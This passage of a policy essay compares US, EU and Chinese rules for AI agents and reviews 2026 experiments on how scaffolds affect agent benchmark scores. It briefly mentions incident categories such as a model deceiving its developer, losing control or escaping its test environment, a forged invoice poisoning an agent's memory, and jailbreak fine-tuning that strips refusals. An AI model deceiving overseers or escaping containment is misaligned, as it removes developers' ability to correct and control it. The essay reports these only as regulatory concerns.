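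Under the order, government agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order rules out using this scheme to require licences, permits or advance clearance.

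Unlike training compute, a model's score on these tests depends partly on the tools and scaffold the testers give it, but the designation still applies to the model. The testing process is classified, so outsiders can't check which scaffold the agencies used.

The order mentions agents only once, in a section on crime. It directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who employ "AI agents to unlawfully access data". The laws used in these cases apply to whoever misuses the agent, regardless of how its model was trained.

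### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers of duties, each added to the ones below:

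- A *frontier developer* has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to. It must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents.
- A *large* frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and regularly report on the risks of its internal use.
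- A *very large* frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It must also have a licensed "independent verification organization" assess its safety measures and report on them at least every six months.

The spending test would cover a young laboratory that invests heavily but earns little, which the states' test of $500 million in annual revenue could miss.

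Registration would be compulsory. A large developer that trained or operated a frontier model without a current disclosure statement would owe $10,000 a day. This makes the scheme the closest federal counterpart to the national registry that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023, but it would register companies rather than models. The statement lists the developer's names, offices, owners and contacts, and has no field for models, tools or permissions. Officials would learn about the models from the separate published reports.

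Adding a tool to a model could require a new report if the change counts as a "substantial modification." The term means a significant change in how a model is deployed, "such as" adding a feature, that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have to issue criteria within 180 days, whereas SB 53 leaves this judgment to the developer. If the criteria covered browser control, for example, a laboratory that added it to a chatbot would have to publish a new report by the time it released the feature. Only the company that trained the model has this duty, so the Chicago firm could connect a payment service to the same model without publishing anything.

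The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's law does. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and deception of the developer. Its author, who is not a lawyer, reads "loss of control" as including any model that breaks out of its isolated test environment. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so a regulator or court might disagree. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

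The bill's definition of catastrophic risk makes permissions indirectly relevant. It covers a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. Whether a manager approved each payment could therefore affect whether an incident qualifies. But the incident must also either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. Fraudulent payments of $40,000 each would reach the financial threshold only if a single incident included more than 25,000 of them.

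King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves technical standards to the verification organizations instead of fixing them in law. That flexibility is a good argument for the assessments, but the rules on which models count are less flexible. The Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold, but only Congress could lower it as training becomes more efficient.

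The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The civil penalty for a violation would be up to $10 million a day.

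### Overriding the states

Federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI began before the bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December the president ordered agencies to challenge such laws, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, as Pillsbury reports. The Colorado law regulates how AI is used, mainly in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, so it might apply to a recruitment agent regardless of its model's size.

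The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock considered its safety framework the best yet proposed at the federal level but judged the draft harmful overall because it would have overridden so many state laws.

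The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risk. It is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would not affect laws that apply to everyone, laws protecting minors or, most importantly for agents, state rules on those who deploy or use AI. States could therefore still regulate an agent's tools and permissions. For example, Illinois could require the Chicago firm to log its agent's payments or have a person approve the large ones.

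Law firms disagree about how much the state laws differ. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws so similar that they amount to a national standard. If Davis Wright Tremaine is right, companies would gain little from a federal override. States would lose more, because they could no longer tighten their rules if the federal ones proved too weak.

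### The Anthropic draft

On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) gives the bill's thresholds as 10²⁵ FLOP and $500 million in revenue. The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's and the same as the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft despite its lower compute threshold. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out their objections, which mostly concern enforcement. Both proposals require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators need no licence and can certify themselves. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what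 counts as a safe model.

To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that halting the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

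Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended Anthropic's draft bill in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft put the company's policy ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wants in law. He argued that a court should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He added that courts already act quickly in workplace safety emergencies. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk came from California law.

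Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are a poor comparison because some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. He would let the government halt a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also notes that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory may be the government's only source of information from inside it.

Anthropic has some reason to worry about abuse. Even Hashim, who is scathing about the draft, describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch". But the FRONTIER Act already provides short orders, a fast hearing and judicial review, so going to court first would add limited protection and could lose valuable time. The criticism of the evaluators seems stronger, because a court that defers to nobody needs good evidence, and the draft does little to ensure that the people collecting it are competent or independent.

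Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on laboratory security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. The last two deal with models working as agents inside a laboratory, an area where the state laws require little detail. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft after the backlash. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

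### Rules for agents in use

Banks have long kept something like a model registry. Federal guidance from 2011 called for banks to keep an inventory of the models they used, including each model's purpose and any restrictions on its use, and to have independent staff check that the models worked. The bank was responsible for the record even if it had bought the model from someone else. This inventory could have been a good place to list an agent's tools and payment limits.

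When regulators revised their model-risk guidance for banks in April 2026, they stated that it did not cover generative and agentic AI models, according to Huyut (2026) in *The Harness Is the Model*. The exclusion may be reasonable, because the old methods were designed for models such as credit scores, which turn data into a number that the bank can later compare with what happened. An agent that refunds fees and blocks cards needs different tests. But the exclusion leaves banks with official model-risk guidance for their credit-scoring formulas and none for their refund agents. Consumer protection law and the general duty to run a bank safely still apply to both. Huyut argues that banks should validate the model and its scaffold as a pair.

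Liability law covers users more directly. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A California firm whose agent paid the wrong supplier could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, although a plaintiff would still have to prove its case. The statute doesn't require the firm to keep records, but a firm that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep them.

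The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done the most detailed federal work on agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests frontier models, asked for comments on how to secure agents, including how to limit and monitor their access to other systems. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. The Great American AI Act draft would have written the Center into law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

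That same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. It explores how an organisation could give each agent an identity, restrict it to the access it needs, and link its actions to the person who authorised them. The Chicago firm would then have a log of which agent sent the $40,000, under which payment limit, and on whose authority.

The firm doesn't have to follow any of this, because NIST's standards are voluntary unless another authority requires their use. For example, NIST published its cybersecurity framework as voluntary guidance in 2014, and a 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use it.

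## One agent under the three regimes

Suppose a ten-person firm sells the invoice agent as a product. The firm uses a large laboratory's model through an API. The agent reads a customer's invoices and email and prepares payments. The first version only writes drafts. The firm then makes four changes, one at a time: it adds a payment tool, adds persistent memory, lets the agent pay up to €5,000 without approval, and replaces the laboratory's model with an open-weight one that it has lightly fine-tuned.

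We can compare the rules by placing the firm and its customer in Shanghai, then Lyon, then San Francisco. California is the most useful American example because its frontier AI law is already in force.

Each change raises two questions. One is whether anybody has to register, report or test something before the new version reaches customers. The other is who bears the loss if the agent later pays the wrong person. Contract, tort, payments and data protection law can make a firm liable even if it had nothing to file.

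### The version that only drafts

In Shanghai, it is unclear whether Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies to the agent. A sale to outside customers probably counts as provision to the public, as Reed Smith expects, but a tool for bookkeepers can hardly influence public opinion or mobilise people. A cautious firm would ask the local regulator and probably register. Registration would not require a security assessment report, but the firm would have to build on a model that already has a filing, so it might have to switch to a Chinese one.

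In Lyon, the firm is the provider of an AI system and the customer is the deployer. Paying suppliers is not a use listed in Annex III, so the firm does not have to register the agent in the EU database (Article 49), although it probably has to mark the generated text (Article 50). The agent also has access to email. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent reading an inbox processes the content of communications, so Article 5 of the ePrivacy Directive applies as well as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

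In San Francisco, the firm has nothing to file, because it isn't a frontier developer under SB 53 (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.11).

If a draft contains the wrong account number, one of the customer's employees still has to make the payment. In all three places, the customer would normally bear the loss first and would have to show that the firm broke its contract or was careless.

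### A payment tool

The agent can now send a payment order to the customer's bank, although an employee still approves each one.

Shanghai's registration papers have no set place to describe tools. If the firm also made an algorithm filing, Article 24 of the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions gives it ten working days to update any filed information that has changed. According to the Guangzhou guide, the public part of that filing describes how the algorithm runs and where the company applies it. Adding the ability to pay bills arguably changes both, but Article 24 doesn't require a new test.

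Chinese officials can consider several components together. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apple's Shanghai subsidiary received clearance in July 2026 for a service combining its own on-device models, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's search. But Forkast also finds that the procedure does not address the risks specific to multi-step actions.

In Lyon, the AI Act requires nothing new, because its rules on substantial modification (Article 3(23)) concern only high-risk systems. Payments law may require much more. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a company that initiates payments for a user from an account at another institution provides a "payment initiation service" (Article 4(15)). The company needs authorisation (Article 11) and at least €50,000 in capital (Article 7), and the national regulator lists it in a public register (Article 14).

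The firm probably needs this authorisation if its own servers send the orders, and probably doesn't if a licensed payment company sends them. Linklaters similarly warns agent providers to consider the limits of payments regulation when structuring such products.

In San Francisco, the new tool creates no duty under AI law. State money transmitter licences generally apply to companies that handle customers' funds, so a company that only passes an instruction to the customer's bank would probably not need one.

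### Persistent memory

The agent now keeps notes on suppliers, including their account numbers. No AI rule under the three regimes clearly requires a new entry, report or test, although a Chinese algorithm filing might again need an update.

Data protection law can apply if the notes concern people, such as freelancers. In Lyon, the GDPR limits how long the customer can keep the notes (Article 5) and may require an impact assessment (Article 35). China's Personal Information Protection Law has similar rules (Articles 19 and 55). California's privacy statute covers only companies that are large or handle a lot of personal data.

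These rules apply less clearly to an agent's memory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists practical problems that include finding a legal basis for memory with no specified purpose and erasing a person's data from it. Responsibility is easier to assign. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority held in February 2026 guidance that the organisation deploying an agent is responsible for the agent's data processing, however autonomously the agent acts. The customer would therefore be responsible for the notes, and the firm would normally process them on the customer's behalf.

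Memory could also make the agent high-risk without anybody intending it. If its notes record which private clients pay late, and it starts recommending who should pay in advance, it may be assessing creditworthiness, a high-risk use under Annex III, point 5(b). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses agents that take on high-risk tasks nobody assigned to them. It considers Article 25(1)(c), on changes of intended purpose, poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour.

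### Payments up to €5,000 without approval

Someone at the customer changes a setting, and most invoices no longer need an employee's approval. Of the four changes, this one probably increases the risk of a wrong payment the most, but no binding AI rule in the three places clearly requires a filing, report or test for it.

In Shanghai, item 6 of the May 2026 Opinions doesn't stop a customer from widening its own authorisation. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think hard limits, such as credit ceilings and access permissions, can keep agents under control, but in this case the customer can raise the limit on its own.

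In Lyon, the agent stays outside the high-risk class because human approval does not affect classification. Arthur Cox also reads the draft guidelines this way.

Whatever the agent's settings, the customer's bank may still require an employee to authenticate each payment unless an exemption applies. Article 97 of PSD2 requires strong authentication, normally two independent proofs of identity, when a payer initiates an electronic payment. Banks can exempt payments to trusted recipients and payments made through dedicated corporate systems that regulators accept as equally secure.

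AI agents in the United States already pay for flights and subscriptions without approval for each transaction, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). The San Francisco firm wouldn't have to tell any AI regulator that its product can make such payments.

### A lightly fine-tuned open-weight model

Finally, the firm downloads a model with 70 billion parameters and trains it on 50 million tokens of invoices and letters. The tools, memory and payment limit stay the same.

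In Shanghai, this change has the largest regulatory effect of the four. If Article 17 covers the service, the firm now needs a national filing with a security assessment report, and officials will test what the model writes. The fine-tuning seems to matter more than the download, because the Guangzhou guide allows registration for services that directly call a filed model through an API "or other means", which might include running an unmodified copy.

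In Lyon, the firm's training is far below the one-third threshold at which it would normally become a model provider:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Under the rule Freshfields gives, if the original model's training compute is unknown, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 1,600 times what the firm used. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines don't specify whether repeated modifications add up. Even if they do, the firm would have to repeat this training every month for about 130 years to reach the threshold.

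Criteria other than compute are also possible. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats minor fine-tuning as insubstantial but jailbreaking, which removes a model's safeguards, as substantial. Under that proposal, even a small amount of training could be substantial if it stopped the model from refusing suspicious requests. For ordinary light fine-tuning, CMS considers the firm only the provider of an AI system.

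The firm may also lose the technical documentation that the laboratory owed it, because Article 53 exempts open-source models without systemic risk.

In San Francisco, the firm still has nothing to file, because its own training is nowhere near 10²⁶ operations.

### The same changes in a high-risk agent

The answers in Lyon would be quite different if the agent had assessed private clients' credit from the start. Once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the firm would have to compare each change with its original conformity assessment. CERRE's list of changes that could affect compliance includes fine-tuning, new tools, additional data sources and different arrangements for human oversight. Any of these could require a new assessment if the firm hadn't foreseen it in the original one (Articles 3(23) and 43(4)). Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a provider can skip tests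 on parts that the change doesn't affect.

A firm could avoid much of this by planning ahead. If the first assessment covers payments up to €5,000 without approval, allowing them later isn't a substantial modification. CERRE calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice for providers. A related rule in Article 43(4) allows predetermined changes to systems that continue to learn. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) builds on that rule in its design for a credit agent with a self-revising scaffold, but presents this as "a design argument, not a compliance opinion".

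### After a wrong payment

Suppose a forged invoice puts a false account number into the agent's memory, and the agent later sends €4,800 to a fraudster without asking anyone.

The customer may not be able to recover the money from a bank. In the EU, a bank has generally executed a payment order correctly if it pays the account number given in the order (PSD2, Article 88). Since October 2025, however, euro-area banks have also had to offer a check of the recipient's name. In the United States, the recipient's bank can generally rely on the number unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people (Uniform Commercial Code, section 4A-207). China's E-Commerce Law, where it applies, requires users to check the amount and recipient before sending a payment instruction (Article 55), and a customer that has turned off approval may not have done so.

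The customer can next bring a claim against the firm. Reed Smith finds no clear rule in Chinese law for dividing liability among developers, model providers, companies and employees, and recommends settling it by contract. Liability is generally based on fault under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, and the Supreme People's Court's recent opinion on generative AI takes the same approach. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* describes similar uncertainty in the United States about whether the user, developer, supplier or merchant should be responsible.

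In California, AB 316 (Civil Code, section 1714.46) would bar the firm from blaming the agent's autonomy in its defense. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still use evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, so the firm could argue that the customer contributed to the loss by removing the approval requirement. The customer could reply that a competently designed scaffold would never have stored an unverified account number.

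According to the website Agent Liability, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats AI software as a product subject to strict liability, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the customer in Lyon would have to rely on its contract and national tort law.

A claim against the model's developer would be even harder, because the firm's scaffold sent the order. After the last change, the firm's only agreement with the developer may be an open licence, which usually disclaims liability.

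### Results

The table lists duties before release separately from liability. Each row adds one change to the version above it.

| Version | China, before release | EU, before release | California, before release | Who answers for a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Firm registers locally, if Art. 17 applies; content checks | No register entry (Art. 49); firm marks text (Art. 50) | Nothing for the firm (SB 53) | Customer first; firm if it broke the contract or was careless |
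| Payment tool | Firm may have to update an algorithm filing (Art. 24); no new test | Nothing under the AI Act; firm may need a payment licence (PSD2, Art. 11) | No AI duty | Same, with a stronger claim if the tool failed |
| Memory | Possible filing update; possible data protection assessment (Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 55) | Nothing under the AI Act unless the use becomes high-risk; customer may need a data protection assessment (GDPR, Art. 35) | No AI duty; privacy law may apply | Same, with a stronger claim if the firm stored unverified details |
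| €5,000 without approval | No clear binding duty; item 6 is guidance | Nothing under the AI Act; bank must authenticate or exempt payments (PSD2, Art. 97) | No AI duty | Disputed: customer removed approval, firm designed the checks |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Firm needs national filing and official content tests, if Art. 17 applies | Firm stays a system provider, well below the one-third threshold | No AI duty | Customer or firm; model developer is harder to reach |

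Replacing the model is the only one of the four changes that clearly leads to a new AI filing and test, and it does so only in China. It leaves the agent's powers as they were. Raising the payment limit gives the agent far more power, but the only binding check on it in the table is a bank's authentication rule.

The regimes differ partly because lawmakers designed them for different purposes. *AI Identity* (2026) compares five jurisdictions and finds that they disagree about what problem rules on AI identity should solve. An investigator could at least trace the firm through China's record of public-facing services, but in Lyon or San Francisco the firm wouldn't appear in any AI register.

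The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may partly fill this gap from December 2027 if the firm supplies the agent as software for customers to install. Under draft guidance that CERRE describes, officials would consider whether an update allows new kinds of attack or increases the impact of known risks. A payment tool could easily do both. But the Act covers cybersecurity, so it wouldn't require the firm to prevent an ordinary duplicate payment. Nannini and colleagues describe harm from the normal operation of agents outside the high-risk class as "a gap that no ex-ante regime currently fills".

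## Experiments on capability: same model, different scaffold

In *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of a set of command-line tasks with one scaffold and 30% with another. The EU treats ability as a property of the model alone, both in setting a compute threshold and in letting providers contest it with benchmark results, so it isn't obvious which figure a regulator should use.

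Researchers published many such experiments in 2026. They agree that scaffolds matter but disagree about how much, largely because they compared different sets of models.

### Dividing up the variation

Suppose two models attempt the same tasks with two scaffolds and have these success rates, in per cent:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 48 | 70 | 59 |
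| Average | 49 | 65 | 57 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The four scores are 7, 3, 9 and 13 points from the overall mean of 57, so their variance is (49 + 9 + 81 + 169) ÷ 4 = 77. Zhang and colleagues split such a total into three parts:

total variance = model + scaffold + interaction

The models' averages, 55 and 59, are each 2 points from 57, so the model part is 2² = 4. The scaffolds' averages, 49 and 65, are each 8 points away, so the scaffold part is 8² = 64. The interaction is the remainder, 77 − 4 − 64 = 9. It arises because scaffold 2 adds 22 points to model B but only 10 to model A. Here it also changes the ranking, since A scores higher than B with scaffold 1 but lower with scaffold 2.

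The scaffold accounts for 83% of the variance in this example and the model for 5%, but these shares depend heavily on which models are compared. Replacing model A with an older model that scores 20 points lower with each scaffold leaves the scaffold part at 64 and the interaction at 9, but raises the model part to 144, which is 66% of the new total.

### Three similar models, three scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled version with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice with each of three scaffolds. The tasks are real software problems, and an agent solves one if its fix passes hidden tests. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history in the model's input and never retried a failed tool call. The improved scaffold summarised old steps, offered only relevant tools and retried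 failures. The full scaffold also checked each step, detected repetitive loops and could return to an earlier state.

| Success rate (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
| Range across models | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

The smallest effect of changing the scaffold, 8.5 percentage points, was larger than the largest effect of changing the model, 5 points. Zhang and colleagues report that the variance across scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance across models. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that both average variances include the interaction between scaffold and model. With the interaction separated out, the scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variance in the table's scores, the model for 3% and the interaction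 for 9%.

Differences in the run logs may explain this result. With the improved scaffold, the models produced fewer malformed commands and made smaller, safer code changes. The full scaffold caught failed edits and useless tests before the agent submitted its work, so the model had a chance to fix them.

The experiment is convincing but narrow. Choosing three similar models keeps the model's share small, as the two-by-two example illustrates, and a scaffold that never retries a failed call is a low baseline. Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to long tasks, but 91 of the 100 tasks would take a person less than an hour. They also count six of nine possible reversals in the ranking of two models, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. They don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 would hold elsewhere.

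### What leaderboards can show

Zhang and colleagues support their thesis with public leaderboards, where some of the differences are bigger. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other with a common scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, than with that scaffold. On another leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold made for coding and 34% with a general one.

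These comparisons are uncontrolled because different teams built the scaffolds, with different budgets, and often chose a model and scaffold to suit each other. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) examined 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold. For those models, nobody can tell how much of the score is due to the scaffold.

Bulut's analysis of all 166 runs attributed 53% of the variance in ability to the model and 38% to the scaffold. Bulut then kept only the 35 runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. The model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%, with 5% for the interaction between them. With so few runs, the scaffold's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. But the split was similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for command-line tasks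 on which many more models appear with several scaffolds: 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 4% for the interaction.

Bulut's analysis and that of Zhang and colleagues mostly answer different questions, although Bulut's figures appear to refute Zhang and colleagues. The SWE-bench submissions behind Bulut's figures span almost three years and include both very weak and strong agents, so the models differ enormously. Bulut's results are therefore more useful for judging whether this year's models are more capable than those of 2023, while Zhang and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of a buyer choosing among this month's best models.

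Small differences in rank may mean little, even on a leaderboard where the model matters most. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) concludes that rankings of bare models look more reliable than they are when analysts treat every difference between model-scaffold pairs as real.

### Larger controlled experiments

Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models with five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials, and repeated everything three times. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12% and the interaction between them for 12%. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs of the same model and scaffold, which experiments that run each task only once can mistake for an effect of the model or scaffold.

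The scaffold often mainly affected whether the agent delivered an answer. Wang and colleagues compared the scaffolds on calculation and record-search tasks, one model at a time. On questions that a model answered with every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points between scaffolds, but the share of questions it answered differed by up to 54 points.

Even when the interaction between model and scaffold is modest overall, changing the scaffold can greatly affect one model's score. Li and colleagues tested five models with four scaffolds on the same 63 command-line tasks. Average scores differed by up to 47 points between models but only about 7 between scaffolds. But when they switched from OpenHands, a widely used open-source scaffold, to a leaner one called PI, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 57% to 30% and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 49% to 60%. Claude went from leading by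 8 points to trailing by 30. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so chance explains some of this 38-point swing, but probably not all of it.

One of their examples shows how a minor design choice can determine the result. The model Kimi K3 had to move text in an image. With both PI and another scaffold, openJiuwen, it issued a command that left the image editor waiting indefinitely. PI sets no time limit on commands, so the agent did nothing more until the 40-minute deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and returned an error. The model then diagnosed the problem and completed the task. A tester who used only PI might have concluded that Kimi K3 couldn't do the task.

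*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a preregistered prediction that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds, which would be convenient for regulators, but did not find that pattern. On the harder questions in GAIA, a test for general assistants, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, the most of any model. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the scaffold's effect.

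Other experiments found smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) measured differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, and only the largest was clearly distinguishable from zero. The amount of text the model processed per solved task differed up to 40-fold. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a set of investment banking tasks, scaffolds had a modest effect on the quality of the work and a large effect on time and cost. By contrast, *MASEval* (2026) compared models of similar capability and found an average gap of 14.2 points between the best and worst model and 12.4 between the best and worst scaffold.

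### Vendors' scaffolds against simple ones

Model developers tune their scaffolds for their own models. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do far better with these scaffolds than in a generic loop, using 570 cases that resemble the invoice agent's work. In one case, an agent must confirm that a charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund before refunding it. Five models each attempted every case three times with their own family's scaffold and three times with the same simple scaffold for all five.

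| Model | Own family's scaffold (%) | Common scaffold (%) | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6 | 58.4 | +4.2 | −0.7 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7 | 56.0 | +4.7 | 0.0 to +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.9 | 53.5 | +4.4 | +1.1 to +7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 62.1 | 59.3 | +2.8 | −1.2 to +6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6 | 35.4 | −6.8 | −11.2 to −2.5 |

Only the intervals for DeepSeek and GLM exclude zero, and GLM did worse with its own family's scaffold. For Claude, GPT and Qwen, the data are compatible with both no effect and a gain of 7 to 9 points. Qwen's two scaffolds gave different results on 134 of the 570 cases, but the overall difference was small because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

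METR (2026) found even less difference between scaffolds. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete half the time. In February it compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and with Codex, OpenAI's coding product, using GPT-5 in both. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead of METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

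This is evidence against a common complaint, made for example in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, that METR's scaffold is "almost certainly worse" than the vendors' products. It isn't conclusive, because estimates of time horizons are very imprecise. In January METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A better scaffold could lengthen the horizon considerably without the difference being statistically significant. The vendors also design their products for a user who checks in from time to time, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond.

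### Scaffolds measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to express such improvements in the unit that thresholds use. Suppose a model trained with *C* FLOP, plus some improvement such as a tool or scaffold, performs as well as an unimproved model trained with *C*′ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is then:

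gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*

Most of the improvements were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold on the test in question, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. These estimates were calculated from other researchers' published results. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

One of their comparisons happens to straddle the EU's threshold. On a short programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS, a scaffold that tries out many solutions and learns from the failures, outperformed GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Davidson and colleagues used rough estimates of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4:

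(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2 × 10²⁴) = 10

The gain was therefore at least tenfold, and a model well below 10²⁵ FLOP did better than one above it. But LATS needed about 80 times as much computation per answer, and GPT-4 would presumably have improved with a scaffold too.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, partly because researchers tend to publish the tests on which their methods do well. The unit often can't be applied to agents, because a bare model can't browse the web or run code however long its developer trains it, so no value of *C*′ exists. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing different scaffolds on the same agent tasks instead, as the 2026 experiments do. Those results are in percentage points, which don't convert easily into FLOP.

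### Better models still matter

Better models have brought large gains over several generations, even when the scaffold stayed the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that a deliberately simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5.

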